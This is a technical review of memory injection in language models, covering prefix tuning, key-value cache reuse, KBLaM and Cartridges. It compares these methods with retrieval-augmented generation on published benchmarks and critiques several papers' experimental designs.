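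$$t'_i = \alpha_i\,\mu + (1-\alpha_i)\,t_i$$

Petrov and colleagues leave out the feed-forward block and the other parts between layers, so that this output goes straight into the next attention layer. That layer scores positions $i$ and $j$ against each other with a matrix $H$, which combines its query and key matrices. Up to a constant, the score is

$$t_i'^{\top} H\, t'_j = \alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^{\top}H\mu + \alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^{\top}H\mu + \alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^{\top}Ht_j + (1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^{\top}Ht_j$$

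The last term is the original score, scaled down. The term with $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ depends on the token receiving attention, so the prefix can raise "tomato" above "salad" in the next layer. The change is still limited in form, because none of the new terms compares the contents of the two tokens with each other, whereas fine-tuning can change that comparison directly.

Wind's memory is added at layer 35 of 36, so it could change how the model attends to the question only in the last layer, if at all. A sentence in the prompt can change this attention from the second layer on.

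Researchers dispute how much the single-layer limit matters in large models. Petrov and colleagues mostly used toy models and left the question open. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes change the attention patterns of deep language models considerably, yet prefix tuning still performs badly on them. They attribute the poor performance to how attention is divided between the prefix and the input. A prefix that is long relative to the input takes so much attention that the model loses information from the input, while a short prefix has less effect as the input grows.

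Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for text prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. When the prompt is much longer than the task it serves, the model will, with high probability, take the same answer from the prompt for all queries that have the same length and last token.

Wang and colleagues responded by moving the memory out of the competition:

$$o = \text{Attn}(C) + \phi(q)^{\top}W$$

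Here $\phi$ is a simple fixed function and $W$ is a trained matrix. The added term still depends on the query, but it takes no attention weight away from the prompt. Trained on one example per class and tested on BigBench tasks, this method scored 71.2% with Llama-2-7B, compared with 67.4% for LoRA and 21.3% for ordinary prefix tuning. With Qwen2.5-3B, the scores were 76.6%, 61.4% and 52.0%, respectively. The trained matrix is also more flexible than a prefix, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from leaving the prompt's attention weight intact.

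### Why a cache computed from text equals the text

The formula for $g$ applies to any cache entries, whatever produced them. A stronger result holds when the entries come from running the model over text.

Let the stored text $F$ have $T$ tokens. We show by induction over layers that positions 1 to $T$ have the same keys and values at every layer whether the model runs on $F$ alone or on $F$ followed by a question.

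- **Before the first layer.** Each hidden state is just the embedding of its token, and the first $T$ tokens are the same in both runs.
- **From one layer to the next.** Suppose the hidden states at positions 1 to $T$ agree going into some layer. The layer computes queries, keys and values from those states and their positions, so these agree too. The causal mask lets position $i \le T$ attend only to positions up to $i$, which all lie inside $F$. The attention outputs therefore agree whatever comes after $F$. The feed-forward block works on each position by itself and cannot introduce a difference, so the hidden states also agree coming out of the layer.

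The question's tokens then attend to identical keys and values whether the model has just computed them or the software has loaded them from disk, so the rest of the computation and the answer are also the same. *Knowledge Packs* gives this proof, which requires a causal mask, position encodings that depend only on a token's index, and decoding without random sampling. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding could in principle still cause small differences.

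In the paper's tests, a stored cache almost always gave the same results as text. The main test used multi-passage questions from HotpotQA, with the two best-matching paragraphs out of ten selected for each question. Qwen3-8B answered 500 questions and Llama-3.1-8B answered 200, once with the paragraphs as text and once with a stored cache of the same paragraphs. All 700 pairs of outputs were identical, byte for byte. Accuracy was 65.2% for Qwen and 61.5% for Llama under both methods, compared with 28.4% and 29.5% with no paragraphs. In a separate test with several rounds of searching, the two methods differed in one of eight comparisons, by one question out of a hundred. The paper attributes this difference to noise, but exactly equivalent methods should produce no difference, so rounding or a formatting error is a more likely cause.

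For this kind of memory, then, "thinking with" and "reading" are the same computation from the first token of the question onwards.

The equivalence also undercuts the paper's claims that the method delivers knowledge without using any tokens and that cached facts, unlike retrieved text, never hit the limit of the context window. The paper counts only the question's 31 to 35 tokens, but the cached facts occupy the same positions, take up the same memory and compete for the same attention as they would as text. The cache saves only the work of processing them again.

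### Errors of formatting

The two methods are equivalent only if the model receives exactly the same sequence. Chat models are trained on text in a chat template, which uses markers to show where the system's instructions, the user's message and the reply begin. When the *Knowledge Packs* test built its caches from the paragraphs without the template, accuracy fell by 6.0 points on Qwen and 5.5 on Llama.

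Accuracy fell most, by 6.4 and 7.4 points, on "bridge" questions, where one article supplies a name that the model must look up in another. On questions that compare two things, it fell by 4.8 points for Qwen and not at all for Llama.

A subtler error occurs when software formats the stored text and the question separately. With Llama, this inserted a second start-of-text marker and an empty system header in the middle of the sequence, which lowered the score by another 1.5 points. The paper recommends formatting the two together, splitting the result at the boundary between them, and checking that the parts join into exactly the sequence a RAG system would send.

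These errors are small, but many claims about injected memory rest on differences of about this size. If a cache of some text scores several points above or below the same text in the prompt, the proof implies that the two conditions differed in some other way. *Knowledge Packs* suggests that formatting may explain earlier reports of caches beating RAG, but this is a guess, since the paper doesn't rerun those studies.

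### Passages encoded separately

The proof requires the stored text to come first in the prompt. This is a severe restriction for RAG because it retrieves a different combination of passages for each question. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Need a Content Delivery Network?*, identify this as one of the main obstacles to using caches as a general store of knowledge. Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, cite a production RAG service in which exact reuse could serve only 8% of requests.

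People want a way around this limit because stored caches can save a lot of time. In a trial by Cheng and colleagues, they cut the response delay from 10.9 seconds to 3.0 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 8,000 tokens of knowledge per request.

The obvious solution is to encode each passage alone and join the caches as needed. Every passage then believes, so to speak, that it starts at position zero, and the positions overlap. This part is easy to fix. With rotary encoding, moving a passage along by $\Delta$ positions takes one further rotation of each key:

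$$k^{\text{new}} = R_{\Delta}\,k^{\text{old}}$$

Values need no correction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KV Packet*, note that this costs almost nothing compared with running the model again.

*Knowledge Packs* tested the uncorrected version on 200 bridge questions with Qwen3-8B. Processing all the text in one pass scored 84.0%, and encoding the second piece with the first already in the cache scored 84.5%. Joining separate caches with overlapping positions scored 78.0%. The paper attributes the loss to broken positions, but the second piece in the joined cache had also never attended to the first, so this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

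Shi and colleagues corrected the positions and measured how much of the documents' benefit was still lost. They tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on 2,150 questions from three datasets. A method scores 0 if it does no better than answering without the documents and 1 if it matches full recomputation of the same text. Reusing an unchanged prefix loses nothing, which is consistent with the proof. The table gives averages for separately encoded passages.

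| Method | What it does | Scientific papers | Single documents | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position alignment | Rotates the keys to their new positions | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| LegoLink | Also recomputes the first two tokens of each passage after the first | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| CacheBlend | Recomputes 15% of the tokens | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| KV Packet | Encodes each passage between trained soft tokens | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

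On multi-hop questions, again from HotpotQA, the models recovered only about a fifth of the benefit of having the documents when the joined caches had correct positions but no other fix. Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.41 of that benefit and Qwen3-8B only 0.03, so for Qwen the joined caches were hardly better than no documents.

This is hard to reconcile with *Knowledge Packs*, where the same Qwen model lost only 6 points even with the wrong positions. Shi and colleagues joined 2 to 43 pieces per question and scored answers by word overlap. *Knowledge Packs* describes joining two caches and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right string. The number of joins may well matter a great deal, but neither paper tests that directly.

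### What separate encoding loses

Suppose one passage says that Emma's husband is Mark, and a later one says that Mark is a doctor. In a normal prompt, the hidden state at the second "Mark" can include the fact that he is Emma's husband, but not if the model encodes the second passage alone. The question's tokens can still attend to both passages, but the model has to link them while it processes the question, with fewer layers left to do so. That would explain why multi-hop questions are affected most. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (2026) likewise attributes the loss that remains after position correction to the missing attention between passages.

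Chen and colleagues think that much of the damage happens at the boundaries between passages instead. When the model encodes each passage alone, each passage's first token absorbs the heads' spare attention, so the joined cache has many such tokens where an ordinary prompt has one. To fix this, they encode each passage with eight trained soft tokens before it and eight after. They use the same sixteen vectors for every document and train them until the model's answers from joined caches resemble its answers from the full text.

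Shi and colleagues' results give this view some support. KV Packet never lets one passage attend to another, yet it had the best multi-hop score in the table. LegoLink, which recomputes two tokens per passage (about 0.4% of the total), also did slightly better on multi-hop questions than recomputing 15%, although its recomputed tokens do attend to earlier passages, so it doesn't only repair boundaries. But each of the three repairs left about half of the multi-hop gap, and the most obvious explanation for much of the rest is the missing attention between passages.

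Other methods try to restore those links. *CacheRepair* (2026) trains a separate network to predict, for every token in a stored passage, how its keys and values would have differed if the model had read all the passages together. *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* trains the model itself to work with passages that cannot attend to one another, then recomputes some tokens. In its tests, this combination was more accurate than every other method except full attention. *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps the caches separate and combines their evidence while the model writes its answer.

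Repairs can also be specific to one version of a model. Shi and colleagues had models read caches that a different version of the same model had written. For most repairs, F1 changed by less than 0.02 on average, but with KV Packet's trained tokens it fell by up to 0.146. Retraining the tokens on the other version's caches recovered the loss, which took about 20 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B.

### Does key-value injection beat RAG?

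Ju, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge Capsules* that retrieved text is at a structural disadvantage because the model must first encode it, whereas their injected keys and values take part in attention directly. They report that their system consistently outperforms RAG.

The argument about encoding doesn't hold up, because retrieved text and injected entries take the same form. After prefill, retrieved text is also a set of keys and values at every layer, and it competes with the injected entries for attention under the same formula. To make those entries, the system extracts facts from documents as triples of subject, relation and object, and turns each into a short sentence such as "SFTSV infection causes fever" (SFTSV is a virus). It then runs the unmodified model over the sentence and stores the resulting cache.

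When a question arrives, the system finds the entity the question mentions in a graph of these facts, follows the relevant links and selects the best triples. It loads their caches as a prefix, together with the cache of a sentence introducing the entity. It also puts the original evidence sentences in the prompt as text. The full system therefore combines RAG with injection, so we need to measure separately what the injection adds.

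Ju and colleagues compared it with four alternatives. GraphRAG uses the graph to select evidence but supplies that evidence only as text. "KV only" in the table is their KV Prefix condition, which finds sentences by ordinary search and supplies them only as caches. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Model and test | Questions | No retrieval | RAG | GraphRAG | KV only | Full system |
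|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 100 | 20.0 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 120 | 16.7 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 15.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedHopQA (small) | 40 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MedHopQA (official) | 342 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 0.0 | 75.4 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 100 | 34.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 67.0 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 120 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 38.3 | 16.7 | 40.8 |
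| Mistral-7B, MedHopQA (small) | 40 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B, MedHopQA (official) | 342 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 0.6 | 33.3 |

The full system beats plain RAG in every row, but GraphRAG, which injects nothing, already achieves most of that advantage. Compared with GraphRAG, the full system gained nothing in one row and between 0.8 and 10 points in six others. The confidence intervals overlap in all seven. The gain for Qwen on HotpotQA is one question, and the 10-point gain on the small medical test is four questions.

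The exception is Mistral on the official medical test, where its score rose from 13.5% to 33.3% and the intervals are well apart. That test accepts only exact DrugBank identifiers, and Ju and colleagues attribute plain RAG's zero scores largely to malformed identifiers. Injection may have helped Mistral write identifiers correctly as much as it helped with reasoning.

Even this gain need not come from injection. The full system gives the model information in a form that GraphRAG doesn't, namely short, clean statements of the selected facts. Two further baselines would help to separate the effects:

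- **The same statements as text.** Put the triples and the introductory sentence in the prompt beside the evidence, in the same order and with the correct template. If this matched the full system, the gain would come from stating the facts concisely.
- **The same caches without the evidence text.** Keep the graph search and inject the selected triples alone. This would show what the caches contribute by themselves.

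The KV-only condition can't stand in for the second of these because it uses a different search. It also scored below the model with no retrieval on both general question sets. Ju and colleagues conclude that injecting retrieved text is useless unless it is first condensed into structured facts. But a correctly built cache of the same sentences, placed first in the prompt, should score the same as RAG. On Natural Questions, Qwen scored 14% with KV-only and 41% with RAG. This gap suggests a fault in how they built or joined the caches, such as a missing template, overlapping positions or separate encoding, unless the condition differed from RAG in some other way, such as injecting at only some layers.

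The ablation by Ju and colleagues, which removes one component at a time, doesn't resolve the question either, because they label the version without the graph as the KV-only baseline but give it the figures of plain RAG. Their hallucination results are also hard to interpret. Higher scores are supposed to be worse, and they present 22.2% on one TruthfulQA measure as better than the bare model's 35.6%, but they present 94.5% on another as good because it is the highest.

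### States that text can and cannot produce

The equivalence proof classifies injected memories by what could have produced them, which matters more than whether they are called text or memory. A cache computed from a passage at the start of the prompt is a state that text produces, so if using the cache gives different accuracy from using the passage itself, there is a mistake in the experiment.

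Joined caches are an in-between case. Each entry came from real text, but in general no single prompt would produce the whole set, because in a single prompt the later passages would have attended to the earlier ones. The repairs above are meant to bring the set closer to what one prompt would produce.

Other states don't correspond to any text. Petrov and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which every text prompt is also a sequence of soft tokens, since its embeddings are vectors, and every sequence of soft tokens corresponds to some set of keys and values across the layers. However, some soft-token sequences match no text prompt, and some sets of keys and values match no soft-token sequence. When they prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, they got 24,426 different completions. By varying one soft token instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without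 searching exhaustively.

In another example, *Knowledge Packs* steers a model's style by adding a scaled difference to cached values, and it notes that no text produces the resulting cache. Almost any small change to a cache yields a state that no text produces exactly, because a context window of fixed length can hold only finitely many texts, while the possible vectors form a continuum. The more important question is whether some text would have had the same effect.

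Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, could test this exhaustively because their models saw only two symbols, heads and tails. They pretrained small networks on sequences from coins of every possible bias, then looked for a prefix of length six to prepare them for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six trained vectors gave optimal predictions, and no sequence of six real flips did as well.

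The reason is clear for an ideal predictor, which estimates the chance of heads as $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. One head in six flips gives 0.25, and no heads gives 0.125. No sequence of six flips gives 0.2, and the estimate keeps changing with more flips.

A long enough sequence of real flips would also have prepared the network for that coin, so in this case the soft tokens were a shorter substitute for more text. When the coin could have one of two biases, 0.2 or 0.8, soft tokens improved the predictions but could not make them optimal, whereas changing the weights could. According to the paper's theory, no text prompt can handle this task well either.

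Results for language models are less clear-cut. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) trained soft prefixes that changed models' answers to logic problems, and the effect carried over from one problem to others. Ordinary phrases changed some individual answers but didn't reproduce that transfer. Nobody can test every possible phrase, so this shows only that the tested phrases were weaker than the soft prefixes.

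Theoretical results differ on how much more a transformer can memorise through soft prompts than through text. Earlier work found that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite set of questions and answers. Yu and colleagues prove that text prompts cannot always do this if their length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. But *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of separate items a transformer can memorise through a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length, and concludes that the advantage of soft tokens over text is also at most linear. Yu and colleagues also assume the same prompt for every question, whereas a RAG system picks new passages each time, so their result doesn't show that retrieval would fail on the same facts.

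The equivalence proof doesn't establish whether a model uses trained caches, soft tokens and added vectors as it would use a longer text, or in a way that no text would produce. Finding out requires an experiment that also gives the model the same information in well-formatted text, at several lengths, and compares more than the accuracy of the final answer.

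## Key-value memories that are trained instead of computed from text

A cache computed from text takes up as much memory and attention as the text itself. A trained cache can be far shorter, but the equivalence proof doesn't cover it, so only experiments can show how accurate it is and how else it affects the model.

### KBLaM: one entry per fact

Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLAM*, built an early system of this kind for lists of facts. Existing tools first turn a set of documents into triples of a name, a property and a value, such as (Mark, profession, doctor). KBLaM then processes each triple as follows:

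1. A sentence encoder, a separate model that turns a piece of text into one vector, encodes "The profession of Mark". It encodes "doctor" separately. Each vector has 1,536 numbers.
2. At every layer of the language model, one trained matrix converts the first vector into a key and another converts the second into a value. These matrices are called linear adapters. (They are not LoRA adapters.)
3. The software stores the resulting pairs, which together take up as much space as the cache of a single token.

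Each token of a question attends to all the stored pairs and to the earlier tokens of the prompt, but the stored pairs don't attend to anything. With *M* triples and *N* prompt tokens, the table of attention weights is *M + N* by *N*, so Wang and colleagues call this rectangular attention. The head mixes memory and prompt by the same formula as before, except that the queries it compares with the memory come from an extra trained matrix. This matrix starts as a copy of the model's own query matrix, and the original weights stay frozen.

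The triples do not attend to each other, so their order makes no difference, and the software can correct a fact by re-encoding one key-value pair. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of triples, whereas the attention computation for processing them as text grows with the square of the text's length. Wang and colleagues fitted more than 10,000 triples into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one GPU, although the model's context window holds only 8,000 tokens.

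So many entries would drown out the question. To prevent this, the software adjusts each memory score when the model is in use:

$$s_m = \frac{\tilde q \cdot \tilde k_m}{\sqrt{d}} + \log C - \log M$$

*C* is 100, the largest number of triples in any training example. The adjustment multiplies the weight of every entry by *C/M*, which keeps the memory's total share roughly steady but also reduces the weight of the one triple that matters. With 10,000 triples, that triple needs a raw score about 4.6 higher to keep the same weight relative to the prompt.

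The adapters learned from about 120,000 triples written by GPT. Each triple's value was deliberately unrelated to its name, so the model could not guess it. Each training example contained 10 to 100 triples and a question. For a tenth of the questions, no triple contained the answer and the correct response was a refusal.

After training, attention in KBLaM's middle layers usually gave the largest weight to the correct triple, although the model wasn't directly trained to do this. On new synthetic triples, KBLaM's answers were about as good as those of a model with the triples in its prompt. Its answers were worse on facts from Enron's emails, which are quite different from the training data, but still better than answers without any facts.

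The text baseline in these comparisons received every triple and ran out of memory beyond 200. The comparisons leave out the most obvious competitor, a RAG system that retrieves a few relevant triples as text. In a test with 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions, both KBLaM and the text baseline refused more answerable questions as the number of triples grew. KBLaM got worse more slowly, but it had been trained on refusals, whereas the text baseline was only instructed to refuse.

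Wang and colleagues also warn that a fixed-length vector can lose exact names and numbers, so KBLaM might correctly output that Mark is a doctor but get his phone number wrong. Their ablations also suggest that entries in the early layers may serve partly as a soft prompt for following instructions, rather than only supplying facts.

### Cartridges: one short cache per document

The *Cartridges* method has no encoder. It optimises the keys and values themselves, separately for each document, in three steps:

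1. **Start from real text.** The frozen model processes the first *p* tokens of the document, and the software keeps their keys and values at every layer. The final cache will have this length, for example 2,048 entries for a document of 100,000 tokens. The first entry stays fixed because attention heads tend to put their spare attention there.
2. **Generate questions.** The software picks a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens and asks the model to write a question or request about it. A second copy of the model answers with the same chunk in view. Five types of general prompt keep the questions varied, and the researchers call the procedure self-study.
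3. **Match the model that has the text.** The model processes each conversation twice, once with the chunk in its prompt (the teacher) and once with only the cache (the student). Gradient descent changes the cache until the student's predictions resemble the teacher's.

The loss is

$$\min_Z \sum_{(x,\tilde c)} \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \tilde c, x_{<i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid Z, x_{<i})\big)$$

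Here *Z* is the cache, $\tilde c$ is the chunk and $x_{<i}$ is the conversation before token *i*. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets of next-token probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

How well a trained cache works depends on both the questions used in training and the loss. A cache trained only to predict the document's own text reproduced it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model could not answer other kinds of question with it. Training on the self-study conversations with ordinary next-token prediction scored 24.9 on MTOB, compared with 33.5 for training to match the teacher. MTOB tests translation from Kalamang, a language with little written material, using a grammar book. Its scores measure the overlap in characters with a correct translation.

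On average across the benchmarks, the trained caches matched the full text with 38.6 times less memory and let a server generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving ranged from about 10 times on LongHealth, which asks about the records of fictional patients, to about 100 times on QASPER, which asks about research papers. The competing compression methods lost accuracy even at twofold compression.

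A trained cache can also cover a document that is longer than the model's context window. A Llama model with a 128,000-token window used a cache trained on a 484,000-token Kalamang textbook. It scored 11 points higher than with the first 130,000 tokens as text, and about as well as with a 60,000-token version shortened by hand. But training a cache of this quality took about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs, so it only makes sense for documents that people will ask many questions about.

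The teacher receives only one chunk at a time, so training includes no examples of connecting facts from distant parts of a document. If the model does connect such facts, it presumably has to combine the entries when it receives the question.

Some of a cache's accuracy also comes from its starting text. In *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, Shepard (2026) repeated the training method on LongHealth records with Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 41.5% with no record, 48.7% with the untrained starting cache and 59.2% after training. Out of 1,000 answers, training corrected 195 wrong answers and made 90 correct ones wrong. None of the cache sizes met both Shepard's accuracy target and a target of tenfold compression.

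### What training changes in the cache

*Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* (Diaz, 2025) compares successive checkpoints of a LongHealth cache during training. Between checkpoints, the values often rotated about ten times as far as the keys. Diaz proposes that the keys work as stable routers that direct a question to the right entries, while the values hold the compressed content.

If so, one cache might work with another's keys. Diaz trained one cache on LongHealth and a second on unrelated text (a company's financial report for the Llama models, a machine-learning paper for Qwen), then replaced the LongHealth cache's keys with the second cache's and kept its values. The table shows how many of 200 questions each model answered correctly. The last column shows the overlap expected if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated, for example 76 × 68 / 200 ≈ 26.

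| Model | Own keys | Swapped keys | Correct both times | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

The totals fall only a little for the Llama models, but the answers change a lot. After the swap, Llama 3.1 8B missed 42 of the 76 questions it had answered correctly before, and correctly answered 34 that it had missed. Some of this is probably guessing, since each question has five options and guessing alone would give about 40 correct answers. Most of Diaz's caches also had only a quarter to a sixth as much training as the best ones in the original work.

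Diaz found that the overlaps are larger than chance and statistically significant. However, the chance figure assumes that all the questions are equally hard. Some are easy even without the patient records, and any two systems would tend to get those right. A better comparison would be the overlap with the answers of a model that has no cache.

The bigger problem is that both caches started from the same text, a Wikipedia article about gradients. If keys barely move in training, the two sets of keys were nearly the same before the swap. The experiment therefore shows that the small changes training made to the keys matter only moderately. Testing whether one document's keys can route questions to another document's content would require caches that started from different texts. Diaz also didn't measure attention weights, where routing should be visible, as it is in KBLaM.

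The angles may exaggerate the difference, since a step of the same size turns a long vector less than a short one. Diaz also cites Petrov and colleagues' limit on prefix tuning as support, but that limit concerns how an attention head ranks the prompt's own tokens, and it holds no matter how much the prefix's keys move.

The *Cartridges* tests on LongHealth give better evidence that the starting entries matter. Caches that started as random vectors scored 29.9%, compared with 51.3% for those that started from the keys and values of random tokens and 55.3% for those that started from the beginning of the document. A plausible explanation is that training reuses keys that the model can already search and mostly changes the values paired with them.

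### Questions about something else

All these tests use questions about the stored document, but in real use a person might load a patient's record and then ask about physics. The original work included a small check on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the trained cache grew, whereas it fell to 45.3% with a LoRA adapter.

In September 2026, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues at Apple published a much fuller test in *Cartridges++*. They set two requirements for a memory *Z* of a document *x*:

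$$R^+ = \mathbb{E}_{q\ \text{relevant}}\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, q) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid Z, q)\big), \qquad R^- = \mathbb{E}_{q\ \text{off-context}}\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid q) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid Z, q)\big)$$

*D* measures the difference between two sets of output probabilities, and both quantities should be small. The model should answer relevant questions as it would with the full text, and off-context queries, which are unrelated to the document, as it would with no document. The full text can also distract a model, so the researchers also ask that a memory do no more harm than the text it replaces. The loss used to train Cartridges covers only the first requirement.

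They measured the two requirements with the following benchmarks.

| Requirement | Benchmark | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Match the full text | QASPER-16, research papers | 103,280 tokens, 78 questions |
| Match the full text | LongHealth-10, ten patients' records | 113,634 tokens, 200 questions |
| Match the full text | MTOB, translation from Kalamang | 138,435 tokens, 50 sentences |
| Match the full text | QuALITY-20, articles with one cache each | 4,162 to 7,323 tokens, 357 questions |
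| Match the bare model | TinyMMLU and MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 1,500 questions |
| Match the bare model | IFEval, instructions that software can check | 541 prompts |
| Match the bare model | Context interference | The 1,500 written answers to the MMLU questions |

Another language model measured interference by reading the reasoning in each general-knowledge answer. It flagged answers whose reasoning quoted the document as evidence or claimed that the document supplied the answer. This model could not see the document and treated every such quotation as invented. That seems reasonable because patients' records rarely discuss general-knowledge topics such as superconductors.

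Laguna and colleagues tested two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and a small Gemma 4 model, with caches from 0.1% to 20% of the document's length. They compared Cartridges with eviction methods, which keep some of the text's original cache entries and delete the rest. On the long documents, the models answered relevant questions much better with Cartridges than with eviction, especially when the cache was very small.

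The order reversed on off-context queries. With an eviction cache, the models behaved much as they did without a document, but with a Cartridge they lost general knowledge, followed instructions less well and referred to the document more than they did with its full text in the prompt. Two other judge models also rated interference higher with Cartridges than with eviction. Neither larger caches nor longer training reliably fixed the problem. It also appeared with the short QuALITY articles, where eviction could match or beat Cartridges even on relevant questions.

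The invented references are often absurd. With the patients' records loaded, the model was asked how the current in a wire compares with the current in the LED lamp it feeds. It quoted a sentence about the current in the patient's hands and in the wire, attributed it to the medical record, and wrongly concluded that the wire carried less current than the lamp. When asked for the Dalai Lama's date of birth, it quoted a passage about a patient with pancreatic cancer and answered 1955 instead of 1935.

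Accuracy scores can miss invented quotations and irrelevant content. With the research papers loaded, the model correctly explained the attraction between electrons in a superconductor, but it cited a sentence that appears nowhere in the papers. In another case, a request to write a short biography of "John Doe" without using commas produced a cancer patient's medical history, which passed because the checker checked only the format.

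These answers don't fit well with the idea that a model "thinks with" injected memory and only "reads" text. The model wrote as though it were reading a document even though its prompt contained none, which makes sense because it had been trained to imitate a model that did have a document in its prompt.

Models with a Cartridge also rarely respond that the document lacks an answer. For each dataset, Laguna and colleagues asked 50 questions about documents that weren't in the cache but came from the same field, such as another patient's record. They didn't tell the model that it could decline to answer. With the full text, with no text and with the two eviction methods tested, the model responded that the information was missing in 36% to 98% of cases. With Cartridges it did so in at most 10%, and the gap remained when they compared caches with nearly equal accuracy. Self-study probably encourages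 this, because the model writes each question from a chunk of text and can still see that chunk when it answers. KBLaM's training, by contrast, included questions that its triples could not answer.

### Why a trained cache is harder to ignore

A head's output includes the memory's average value multiplied by *g*, the memory's share of the head's attention. During its original training, the model learned to give little attention to text that is irrelevant to the question. Cached text and eviction caches keep the keys and values that this training produced, so they usually have little effect on the output when the text is irrelevant.

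Gradient descent changes the entries of a Cartridge to make them useful for questions about one document, but the loss does not penalise entries that also affect answers to unrelated questions. The trained keys might attract attention from those questions, or the trained values might have a strong effect even when they receive little attention.

Diaz's measurements suggest that the values are responsible, since the keys hardly change. Suppose the memory gets 5% of a head's attention on an unrelated question. The values of ordinary text may have weak effects or largely cancel out, but if training has put the same message into many of the values, roughly "answer from the document", even 5% could change the reply. A constant push, like the one Petrov and colleagues found in trained prefixes, would explain the invented quotations. But this explanation is a guess, because Laguna and colleagues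 compared the models' answers, not their attention shares.

Their results for Attention Matching, another 2026 method, provide some support for this. Attention Matching keeps selected keys from the original cache but calculates new values and a bias that adjusts each entry's score. It fits the values and biases on sample queries so that each head gives the short cache the same total weight as the full one and gets the same average value from it. If both match, the head's output is the same as with the full cache, whatever else is in the prompt. Attention Matching did more damage on off-context queries than eviction, but generally less than Cartridges. Keeping the original keys therefore doesn't prevent interference by itself, although the biases may cause some of it.

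Position doesn't seem to be the cause. A Cartridge occupies the first positions, and the question comes immediately after it, whereas an eviction cache keeps the original distances. Moving the question to where the full document would have ended reduced interference but also removed most of the Cartridge's benefit on relevant questions.

### Two remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to use the document only when it is relevant. This reduced interference in some cases but did not restore the model's normal behaviour. Laguna and colleagues therefore changed how the cache is trained and, separately, when the model uses it.

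Their first remedy mixes ordinary requests into the training data. For these examples, the teacher is the same model without any document, so the loss trains the cache to supply the document's content in some conversations and leave the model's behavior unchanged in others. Even when ordinary requests made up only 1% of the training tokens, the models regained much of their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, and interference fell. The researchers recommend 5%, which reduced accuracy on the document little or not at all. Very large fractions made the cache worse at supplying the document's content. They compared caches after the same number of updates, so extra training doesn't explain the improvement.

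The second remedy, a router, leaves the cache unchanged and decides whether to load it:

1. The model processes the question without the cache, and the software averages the question's hidden states at layer 18.
2. The software compares this average with those of stored self-study questions and takes the mean similarity to the ten nearest.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold, the model answers without the cache. Otherwise it processes the question again with the cache loaded. The researchers set the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary requests held back for this purpose would pass.

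On the three long datasets, the router accepted over 90% of relevant questions and rejected over 90% of unrelated ones. General knowledge and instruction following returned almost to the bare model's level, and the model kept most of its accuracy on questions about the document. A small separate encoder also worked well as the router, so routing doesn't require the main model's hidden states. Both remedies also worked on Gemma and in conversations that switched between the document and other topics.

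If the router wrongly rejects a relevant question, the model answers it without help from the document. The router would probably also struggle with a question about the wrong patient, because it looks much like the self-study questions. Training on mixed data avoids this yes-or-no decision, but the memory can still interfere somewhat with requests unlike those in the mix.

### Loading several caches together

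For any one question, most caches in a collection of documents are irrelevant, so caches also must not interfere with each other. *Cartridges* joined caches of company reports in pairs without further training. With these pairs, the model predicted the correct answers to questions about both companies better than it did with a single cache or with a prompt whose text was cut to fit. The comparison favored the pairs, because neither alternative contained all the information.

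Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, found that this doesn't extend to larger numbers of caches. They trained one cache for each of 20 LongHealth patients with Qwen3-8B, at twentyfold compression. Accuracy was 73.6% with only the correct patient's cache loaded, but fell to 26.0% with all 20 loaded, below the 37.5% that the model scored with no records.

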